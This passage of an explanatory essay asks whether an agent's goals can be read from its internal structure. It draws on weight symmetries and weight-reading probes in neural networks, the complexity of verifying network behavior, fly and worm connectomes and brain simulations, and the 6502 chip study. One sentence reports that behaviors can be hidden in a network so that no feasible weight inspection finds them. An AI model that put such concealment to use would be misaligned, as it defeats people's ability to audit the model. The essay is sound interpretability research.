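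Networks whose units use analytic functions are easier to tell apart by testing. These functions are so smooth that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere. Sarangi and colleagues proved that almost any set of 2q + 1 test inputs is enough to distinguish any two such networks that compute different functions, where q is the number of parameters. For networks with 1,000 parameters, 2,001 tests would be enough, provided that the experimenter can read the exact output numbers and not only see which action the agent takes.

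### Many networks with one behavior

In neural networks, part of multiple realizability has an exact mathematical form. Take a network with one layer of hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output, and let each apply the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ) + s,

where unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, outgoing weights aᵢ and an added constant bᵢ, and s is a constant added at the end.

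The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so reordering the hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change f. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights doesn't change f either. For example, 3 tanh(2x + 1) equals −3 tanh(−2x − 1) for every x. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, and 2⁶⁴ possible choices of sign, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Multiplying them gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁸ sets of weights that all compute the same function.

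*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof of a result that goes back to 1992 about tanh networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks have no redundant units and compute the same function, even on only a small region of inputs, then they have the same number of hidden units and differ only in the order and signs of those units. A unit is redundant if its output is constant, if nothing uses its output, or if it duplicates another unit up to sign. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) extends the result to almost all tanh networks with any number of layers. In these networks, the function therefore determines the weights, except for the order and signs of the units.

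Other architectures allow more ways to change the weights without changing what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the known cases. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same function. In a linear network, whose units pass on their sums unchanged, one can multiply one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse. The attention layers of language models allow similar changes. According to *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026), the number of such symmetries in general is still an open question.

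### An experiment with 1,000 linear networks

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals can't be found in weights because of multiple realizability, meaning that many different sets of weights can realize the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' centers and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. With enough networks to judge by, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They acknowledge that the design of the probes could be to blame, but conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights.

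We can check this conclusion on a linear network, because its function is easy to write down. If the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, the output is W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, plus a constant if the units have biases. The product W₂W₁ is the classifier, and it lists how much each input counts toward the decision.

Suppose a network controls a mouse. It has two inputs, the smell of cheese and the brightness ahead, and the mouse walks forward if the output is positive. The table shows three such networks, each with two hidden units.

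| Network | First layer | Second layer | Product | Input that moves the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2), (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | Smell |
| 2 | (3, 1), (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | Smell |
| 3 | (1, 2), (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | Brightness |

For network 1, the product is −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 0). Network 3 has the same first layer as network 1 and the same second layer as network 2, yet it responds to brightness and they respond to smell. Multiplying the two layers shows which input matters, which can't be determined from either layer alone. So far as such a simple classifier has a goal at all, its weights encode it exactly. The products will differ if two tasks require different dividing lines. If the tasks require the same line, the trained networks behave alike, and no method should be able to tell them apart.

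The symmetries also suggest why a linear probe would fail. Training usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, and reversing the signs around a hidden unit does not change the network's output. Each of the weights around that unit therefore averages zero over many networks, whichever task they learned. A linear probe multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the results, so its average score is the same for both tasks, leaving aside any constant at the output. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the layers together, but it would have to do so from at most 1,000 examples. This explanation assumes that the networks had a hidden layer, but Rajcic and Søgaard do not give the number of layers. Without a hidden layer, the raw weights would already be the classifier, and the result would be puzzling.

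In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that comes close to the missing test. They studied a popular form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network on narrower data. This form adds the product UVᵀ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Inserting any invertible matrix R and its inverse between U and Vᵀ leaves the product unchanged, as in a linear network. They fine-tuned 2,046 copies of an image generator on different selections from ten classes of picture, and trained readers to predict which classes each copy had been fine-tuned on. A reader given U and V separately was right 49.6 percent of the time, which is about chance, while one given the product was right 88.9 percent of the time.

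The reader of the separate matrices was tested on which pictures a network had seen, not on goals. It failed, as the probes on linear networks did, even though the information was there and Putterman and colleagues proved that a reader of its type can in principle represent the answer. A chance score on raw weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights lack the information.

### Readers that ignore reordering and rescaling

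Researchers can keep the numbering of units from distorting a reader's answers in several ways. They can put every network into a standard form first, for example by sorting its units. They can design the reader so that reordering the units doesn't change its answer, as in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023). Or they can train the reader on many reordered copies of each network. Atkinson did this with networks that each recognize one of 1,000 kinds of image. The right kind was among the reader's top ten guesses 47 percent of the time without the copies and 86.2 percent of the time with up to 400 copies of each network.

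In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that read a network's weights respond to the network's function or to features of its weights that don't affect that function. In one experiment, each network stored a picture of one of six shapes. Given a point's coordinates, it indicated whether the point was inside the shape. A reader that used summary statistics of the weights named the correct shape 96.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 24.2 percent when Cha and colleagues reordered and rescaled the networks' units without changing any picture. When they first brought the weights to a standard scale, a reader of the same type scored 97.5 percent on both the original and the altered networks.

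Atkinson did the reverse, moving units without moving all of their weights. This destroys a network's function but leaves the overall statistics of its weights largely unchanged. The reader became less accurate but still predicted the original kind of image much better than chance, so its predictions depended partly on something other than what the network does.

Two networks with similar weights can behave differently. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025) trained a program to compress the weights of small image classifiers and then reconstruct them. When the program was trained only to match the weights, the reconstructed classifiers were less accurate than the originals. Also training it to match the classifiers' outputs on sample images made the reconstructions much more faithful.

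In principle, a reader can ignore the order of a network's units without losing anything that matters for behavior. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that such readers can approximate any property of a network's function that changes gradually as the function changes. The theorem doesn't cover whether the robotic mouse ever turns around, because a tiny change in the network's output can decide that. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right reader.

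The proof also relies on these readers being able to run a forward pass of the network whose weights they receive. A reader that does this is running a copy of the network, so its evidence is the network's behavior. Some experimental results also support this. Cha and colleagues studied networks that store handwritten digits. A reader given everything in the hidden layer, along with the outgoing weights and the output constant, identified 38.7 percent of the digits. A reader given the network's outputs, computed from those same numbers, identified 81.5 percent. All the information was present both times, but the reader used it much better once the researchers had computed the outputs.

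These results weaken the argument from multiple realizability, which is that an agent's goal can't be read from its structure because many different structures can have the same goal. Goals would be unreadable from structure only if the same structure could have different goals. For example, people can read the letter A in many different handwritings.

Networks with the same goal can have different policies, which is a harder problem. One cheese-seeking network may follow the left-hand wall while another cuts across open squares, and reordering the neurons of one cannot turn it into the other. Animals with different nerve circuits can also behave alike. A reader has to learn what all cheese-seekers have in common, and no theorem about symmetry establishes how many examples that takes.

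### What the inputs and outputs stand for

The same structure can have different goals depending on what it is connected to. In the table above, network 1 responds to its first input, but we know that this input is the smell of cheese only from the column headings. If an engineer connects the same network to a sensor for the smell of cats, the mouse will walk toward cats. If the engineer instead reverses the wires to the mouse's legs, it will back away from cheese. The weights are the same in each case. They determine how input numbers are turned into output numbers, but the mouse's policy about cheese also depends on what the inputs measure and what the outputs control.

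Some of these facts are easy to obtain. The sensors and the wires to the legs are part of the structure, so an observer can record them. For a language model, the corresponding fact is the vocabulary, the list that matches each token to a number. If someone shuffled the list, the same weights would produce gibberish. With the right list, a reader can identify the inputs and outputs, which are pieces of words that people already understand.

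Other facts about what an agent seeks depend on things outside the agent. The mouse imagined by Rajcic and Søgaard knows only that it wants something yellow. A complete record of its brain and eyes might show that yellow light makes it approach, but not that the yellow things where it grew up were pieces of cheese. If a second mouse with an identical brain grew up among yellow flowers, one could say that the first mouse seeks cheese and the second seeks flowers. Likewise, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not anything in the astronaut's head connects the two.

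Dependence on the environment limits what we can learn from structure about what an agent desires more than it limits predictions of the agent's choices. If we know that the mouse approaches yellow and where the yellow things are, we can predict where it will go in a new maze. If the maze contained a yellow sponge, assuming that the mouse seeks yellow would even give a better prediction than assuming that it seeks cheese. Calling the goal cheese requires knowing the mouse's history or its usual surroundings, and philosophers disagree about which of these gives an internal state its meaning.

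### The cost of working out what weights imply

Even with the inputs labeled, a reader may be unable to answer a simple question about a policy in any reasonable time, such as whether any maze makes the mouse turn away from cheese right in front of it. A forward pass shows what the mouse does in one maze. To answer the question for all mazes, the reader needs to either try each one or find a proof from the weights.

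In a 2017 paper on a verification program called Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that questions of the form "Is there an input within these limits that gives an output within those limits?" are NP-complete for ReLU networks. A question belongs to the class NP if one can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution is an input, and a forward pass checks it. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

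The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let x, y and z be 0 for false and 1 for true. The condition "x or y or not z" becomes

1 − relu(1 − x − y − (1 − z)),

which equals 0 if x and y are 0 and z is 1, and equals 1 in all other cases. A network can compute one such expression for every condition in a puzzle and add up the results, with a few extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether any input makes the total equal to the number of conditions is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution, and puzzles of this type are known to be NP-complete.

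The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to analyze, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a good program can often skip most of the patterns. Katz and colleagues used such a program to prove properties of drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Language models are vastly larger, and a question like "Does it ever act against its user?" is much harder to state as numerical limits.

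People sometimes cite a stronger result. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops (the halting problem). An algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever steers a mouse to cheese could also tell whether any program P stops, by checking a new program that first runs P and then steers the mouse to cheese. The new program steers the mouse to cheese only if P stops.

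Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass, because a forward pass always stops after a fixed number of steps. Its input is also a limited list of numbers with a limited number of digits, so a table of all inputs and outputs exists in principle. The only obstacle is the table's size, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. A language model that works in a loop, writing notes and reading them back, is more like an ordinary program. If its notes and running time were unlimited, no general method could decide what every such system would eventually do, although someone might still prove what a particular one would do.

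Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide certain behaviors in a network so well that no feasible inspection of its weights would find them.

### Whether the algorithm can tell goals from mistakes

Even if someone overcame all of this and described a network's whole policy in terms of cheese and corners, the description would not distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's cheese-loving mouse from the cheese-hating one that plans as badly as possible. But structure also includes the algorithm, the steps that lead from input to action, and two networks with the same policy can go through different steps.

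Structure can sometimes help show whether an agent doesn't value something or just failed to find it. Suppose a mouse ignores a piece of cheese that lies five moves away around a corner. It may not think the cheese is worth the walk, or it may not look far enough ahead to find it. If its network scores every square within three moves and heads for the best one, the mouse probably failed to find the cheese. Extending the search to five moves without changing the scores would test this explanation, since the mouse should then go around the corner.

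The algorithm is less help with the cheese-hating mouse. The mouse's network might have a tanh unit whose value rises as the mouse gets closer to cheese, and later units that select the move for which this value is highest. Reversing the signs of the tanh unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights produces a network in which the value falls near cheese and the later units select the lowest. The two networks are equivalent and differ only in notation, even though the second could be described as avoiding a cost, or as hating cheese and always choosing the worst option.

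An interpreter can settle the question by adopting a rule, for example that an agent wants whatever its planning promotes. By that rule, both networks want cheese. The rule is sensible and fits the causal account of values, but the interpreter has to assume it rather than read it from the structure, just as an observer of behavior has to make assumptions about rationality.

The rule also needs a part of the network that plans and a quantity that the planning promotes. Some networks may have neither. Others may contain a quantity that looks like a measure of reward but does not steer their actions, such as the estimates of the CoinRun agent's critic.

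Understanding an agent's algorithm completely may not reveal which parts of it reflect values and which reflect mistakes. Suppose a mouse's network halves the score of a piece of cheese for every move needed to reach it, so that the mouse always settles for a nearby crumb. A reader of the weights could find the factor of one half and use it to predict the mouse's choices, but nothing in the weights would show whether the mouse cares less about later meals or is bad at waiting for what it wants.

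## Predicting an animal's behavior from its wiring diagram

An artificial network's weights and architecture are enough to compute its behavior, even if nobody can interpret them. Biologists have no comparable record of any animal. The closest thing is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, and they now have complete ones for a few small animals. They have used these maps to predict which neurons make a fly eat, groom itself or prepare to escape, and many of the predictions were right. Correctly predicting what a neuron does does not by itself show what the animal wants, so it matters what each study predicted and how much the researchers had to add to the map.

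### How a connectome is made

To map a fly's brain, researchers stain it with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Software traces each neuron's branches from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. For the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, the corrections took 33 person-years. The result is a table where the entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Researchers add a plus sign to the entry if they know neuron j is excitatory, meaning it makes neuron i more likely to fire, and a minus sign if they know it is inhibitory, meaning it makes neuron i less likely to fire.

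The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was the first animal to have its complete connectome mapped. Its hermaphrodites have 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that researchers spent a decade tracing them with felt-tip pens on printed images before publishing the map in 1986.

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues), published in September 2026, added a map of a male. In their 2025 preprint, the team counted 166,691 neurons and sorted them into 11,691 types. The male map includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings, so a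 researcher can follow a path from the eye to the neurons that move a leg within a single animal.

### What the map leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons but not how strongly one affects the other. That strength depends on how much transmitter, or signaling chemical, each synapse releases and on the receptors that detect it. The images also don't directly show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Software can predict the transmitter from a synapse's appearance, but it makes mistakes. Kyllmann and Keesey also point out that in flies glutamate can have either effect, depending on the receptor.

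Some signals bypass these synapses. The fly maps largely omit electrical synapses (gap junctions), where current flows directly from one cell into another. Neurons also release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides, which can spread through the tissue and change how distant cells respond. *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience* (Chang, 2024) describes the worm's neuropeptide signaling as a dense "wireless" network alongside the wired one.

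A wiring diagram also leaves out the properties of the cells. Two neurons with the same connections may need different amounts of input before they fire, or one may fire steadily and the other in bursts. The diagram doesn't include the muscles and joints that turn the nervous system's signals into movement. And because researchers have to kill the animal to slice its brain, the diagram shows its wiring at only one moment. Sprecher (2024) notes in *Disentangling how the brain is wired* that synapses change with experience, age and even the time of day.

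Many of these missing facts are still structural. A dead brain contains receptors and gap junctions, and a more thorough map could include them.

Whether a *C. elegans* worm approaches something or flees it can depend on facts that a map of its ordinary synapses leaves out. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues, 2019) describes the worm's response to a scent that other worms release. Hermaphrodites normally avoid the scent, using ordinary synapses from a sensory neuron called ADL. Another neuron, RMG, connects to ADL through gap junctions and can suppress the avoidance, so that the worm is attracted instead. Whether RMG does this depends on the activity of a neuropeptide receptor. A map of only the ordinary synapses would show the pathway for avoidance but not when the worm uses it.

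### How hunger reverses a choice

Hunger can reverse a worm's preference in a similar way. Elissa Hallem and colleagues found in 2019 that well-fed worms move away from carbon dioxide, while starved worms move toward it. Dopamine promotes avoidance in fed worms, and a related chemical, octopamine, promotes attraction in starved ones. The same neurons and synapses can serve both responses.

Suppose a fly tastes food that is both sweet and bitter, and it eats if a certain neuron receives more excitation than inhibition. This neuron has 10 excitatory synapses from sugar-sensing neurons and 10 inhibitory synapses from bitter-sensing ones. The excitation is 10 times the firing rate of the sugar-sensing neurons, and the inhibition is 10 times the firing rate of the bitter-sensing neurons.

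| State of the fly | Sugar neurons, spikes per second | Bitter neurons, spikes per second | Total input | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 30 | 40 | 10 × 30 − 10 × 40 = −100 | Refuses |
| Hungry | 60 | 40 | 10 × 60 − 10 × 40 = 200 | Eats |

The numbers in the table are invented, but real flies have a mechanism of this kind. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) reports that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and on some of the neurons they contact, and that thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. The connectome is the same in both rows. An observer could learn from it that sugar and bitterness compete, but would also need to know how hungry the fly is to predict which one wins.

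The fly may have had the same value in both rows, such as keeping itself fed, which makes bitter food worth eating only when food is scarce. But if a connectome doesn't record hunger, researchers can't use it to distinguish that fly from one that always refuses bitter food.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much the details missing from a wiring diagram can matter, using a circuit whose wiring biologists already knew. The circuit is part of the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz and colleagues simulated each group as one cell and connected the cells with the seven synapses of a simplified version of the known circuit.

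They then tried every combination of a range of settings. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell at a fixed voltage. The other three could have any of six. The cells came in five, five and six versions, which differed in the channels that let electric charge through their membranes. This makes

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits.

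Of these, 4,047,375, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if each of 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total.

The circuits that passed varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of cell versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the second group in the sequence to the third, was weak in nearly all of them. This is another case of multiple realizability, and as with artificial networks, someone with enough information could still work out what each circuit does.

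Other simulations in the study are a greater problem for anyone who has only a connectome. Circuits with identical synapses, including their strengths, produced very different rhythms when their cells differed. In one circuit, two of the three cells were silent and the third fired steadily, while another circuit produced bursts in the right order. A diagram that records only which cell contacts which would contain even less information. All seven synapses have nonzero strength in 4.8 million of the 20 million circuits, so those circuits would all have the same diagram.

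Real lobsters may not vary as much as the simulations. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show how widely the properties of living circuits range. But even if healthy lobsters are more alike than the simulations suggest, an observer who has the wiring of one lobster still needs to know the properties of its cells. Those properties may even matter more than the strengths of the synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports later simulations in which the circuit's rhythm survived changes to its synapses better than changes to its cells.

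### Feeding and grooming in a simulated fly

Shiu and colleagues built a simulation of the female fly's brain, with about 127,400 neurons, although the lobster results might suggest that nobody could predict much from a connectome alone. The simulation leaves out nearly everything the connectome doesn't record. It treats all neurons as identical and includes no gap junctions, neuropeptides or hunger.

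Each simulated neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts (mV), and an input g, which fades quickly. The voltage follows the input according to

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5,

with time in milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it contacts by 0.275 mV per synapse, upward if it is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV, and then returns to rest. These equations imply that a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses. Through a weaker connection, several spikes have to arrive close together. The change per synapse was the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They took the rest from the connectome, from software that guessed each neuron's transmitter, and from earlier research on flies.

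Shiu and colleagues first activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar. In a living fly, sugar makes the proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, extend toward the food, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. MN9 also fired in the simulation. To check that this depended on the fly's own wiring, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 fired in every run with the real connectome but in only 1 of 100 runs with a shuffled one.

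A larger test covered 106 types of neuron in and around the brain's feeding region. For each type, Shiu and colleagues predicted from the simulation whether activating it would make MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which light activates that type and checked whether the flies lifted the proboscis.

| Prediction | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 will fire | 10 types | 1 type |
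| MN9 will not fire | 4 types | 91 types |

The predictions were right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95.3 percent. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 types, or 86.8 percent. The simulation is more impressive at finding the types that do have an effect. It identified 10 of those 14, with one false positive.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of their 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The figure is 84 percent without the test of 106 neuron types, in which "no" was usually the right answer. The predictions were about parts of a circuit, such as "this type of neuron responds to water" or "flies will extend the proboscis less often if we silence this type," so the percentages don't measure how much of a fly's behavior the simulation predicts. Shiu and colleagues expect the simulation to predict which neurons matter,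 but not to give accurate firing rates.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor, responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier researchers had suggested that it attracts flies to salt. In the simulation, activating these neurons made MN9 fire less. Strong activity in bitter-sensing neurons could silence MN9 completely even when the sugar signal was strong, but strong activity in the Ir94e neurons could not. Experiments on living flies matched these predictions. Activating either group with light made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution. When the solution was 20 times as concentrated, only activating the bitter-sensing neurons still stopped them.

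In flies, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, contact aBN1, a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The simulation predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the simulation, JO-F did not strongly activate aBN1 because it also excites three other neurons that inhibit aBN1. Based on the direct synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate aBN1, so tracing the effects through the whole network gave a better answer.

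Most of the wrong predictions involved features of real neurons that the simulation leaves out. Simulated neurons fire only when something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron can't act by quieting a cell that fires on its own. This probably explains why the simulation failed to predict that an inhibitory type called Phantom would make the fly extend its proboscis. It also failed to predict that flies need a type called Usnea to start feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the simulation doesn't include. They blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

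Feeding and grooming are easier to predict from wiring because only a few steps lead from the sensory neurons to the motor neurons, and ordinary synapses carry most of the signals. In the worm, much of the signaling happens outside the synapses, and researchers have found that the wiring does not predict well how activity spreads from neuron to neuron. DiLoreto and colleagues conclude that, more than thirty years after biologists mapped the worm's physical connections, those connections still can't predict how its nervous system as a whole produces behavior.

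### Supplying the task

Researchers can also infer missing cell properties from what the circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They built an artificial network with the wiring of 64 types of neuron, copied across the field of view to give 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers: two for each type of neuron and one for the strength of each kind of connection.

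To find these numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to work out how things move in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. They then compared the simulated neurons with real ones, using the results of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the eye's pathways respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median result across the trained networks was correct for all 32 types that experimenters had tested. Lappalainen and colleagues also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons as the ones that respond to movement in a particular direction.

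These results required both the wiring and the task. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the network still predicted which neurons prefer light and which prefer dark, but it predicted the responses to direction poorly. Even training didn't always lead to the right answer. They trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task. T4c, a neuron that responds to upward motion in living flies, responded to upward motion in some of the networks, to downward motion in others, and to neither in the rest. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4 percent.

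Prediction was difficult partly because the strengths of the connections were unrecorded. In a separate experiment, Lappalainen and colleagues built networks that recognize handwritten digits, then retrained copies using only the record of which units were connected. When the networks had 10 percent of their possible connections, the activity of units in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with that in the originals. With 80 percent, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the copies also started from a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation rose above 0.9 in both cases.

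The researchers supplied the circuit's purpose themselves rather than reading it from the wiring diagram. They knew from decades of experiments that this part of the brain detects motion, and used that knowledge to fill in the missing numbers. An anatomist who didn't know what the circuit was for would have to guess a task, train a network on it and check the simulated neurons against recordings from live animals.

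Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, came closer to reading a function from wiring alone. Seung used the connections of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system to predict that these neurons help the fly see shapes and that each responds best to edges at a particular angle. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings later verified the predicted circuit. The method works because the neurons of a fly's visual system form a regular grid that matches the lenses of its eye, so an anatomist knows where in the field of view each input comes from. A cell that collects signals from a row of neighboring points should respond to a line along that row. The prediction covers what a neuron detects, but not what the fly would do about the shape.

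### Predictions about untested neurons

Researchers have also used the newer maps to choose untested neurons and predict what they do. Flies escape from danger with the help of the giant fibers, a pair of large neurons that carry the command from the brain to the nerve cord. In a study that Kyllmann and Keesey describe, researchers searched a map of a male fly's nerve cord for every synapse onto the output branches of the 1,314 neurons that descend from the brain. Synapses there can block or strengthen a command from the brain. The researchers found eight neurons, of a type called AN08B098, that contact the giant fibers' output branches, and predicted that they would modulate the escape circuit. When the researchers activated these neurons with light, the giant fibers became easier to excite. Staining showed that the eight neurons use acetylcholine, which is usually excitatory in a fly's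 nervous system.

Another group simulated the male fly's nerve cord and searched for circuits that could produce a rhythm. Their simulation suggested that DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, would drive a rhythm. Activating it in living flies produced rhythmic leg movements that differed from walking.

A third case involves something closer to a motive. A fly's brain contains two types of neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2. Each type receives input from one of two pathways for seeing fly-sized objects and inhibits the other pathway, an arrangement that looks like a switch between the two. The connectome also showed that neurons involved in aggression connect to this switch, so researchers predicted that the fly's internal state would affect how it handles the sight of another fly. They later found that aggressive behavior depends on the switch. The connectome let them locate where aggression acts on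 vision, but they knew which neurons were involved in aggression only because earlier experimenters had studied those neurons in behaving flies.

### Walking with the wrong brain

Since the male connectome includes the nerve cord, researchers could connect the whole map to a simulated body and watch how the simulated fly behaves. If it walks like a real fly, the simulation might seem to have captured something about the animal.

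In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three coauthors tested this idea with a deliberately absurd combination: they connected a simulation based on the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. Signals from the body went into the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They trained this network by reinforcement learning to imitate the movements of real flies, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. They call the result "biologically meaningless" and warn that a model can reproduce an animal's behavior without reproducing its biology.

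The behavior came from the trained network at the interface, which only had to learn some relationship between the activity it received and the leg movements that earned a reward. A worm's neurons can supply that activity as well as a fly's. Shiu and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, had a single adjustable number and no trained component, and it stopped working when they shuffled the connections. Shuffling is a useful check for any simulation that combines a connectome with training, because if the simulation can learn the behavior equally well with shuffled wiring, its success is not evidence about the animal's wiring.

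Soon after the male connectome appeared in September 2026, people posted videos of simulated fly brains that seemed to play the video games Beat Saber and Doom, move through Minecraft, steer a robot and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code was available. Most of those lacked a complete loop in which the fly's senses affect its neurons, the neurons move a body, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

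The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that it was overtrained on one piece of music and failed on others. It made little use of the visual input, so it had mostly learned a fixed sequence of movements. Other projects placed a flexible trained policy on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until it performed the task. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point." The fly's behavior in such a video reflects the aims of whoever chose the reward. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that getting an intact connectome to work from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

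Xu (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports a more careful attempt, which researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented in November 2026. They connected the neurons of the nerve cord to a digital fly with 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other sensors, matching each muscle with the motor neurons that contract it. They used machine learning too, but when they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, they also examined the neurons that descend from the brain and found activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating these simulated neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. The comparison with living neurons is better evidence than the walking, because the worm-fly hybrid could also walk.

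### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined what neuroscientists' usual methods would reveal if they had recorded every connection, strength and cell property in an animal. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that ran early home computers and the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. Because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, this map was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

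Engineers can explain in a few sentences how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out an operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording asked whether a neuroscientist could work this out from the data.

They first used an algorithm that sorts neurons into types according to their connections. It divided the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. They then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors help with basic operations, such as addition, that happened to matter for starting that game, but a careless researcher might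 conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

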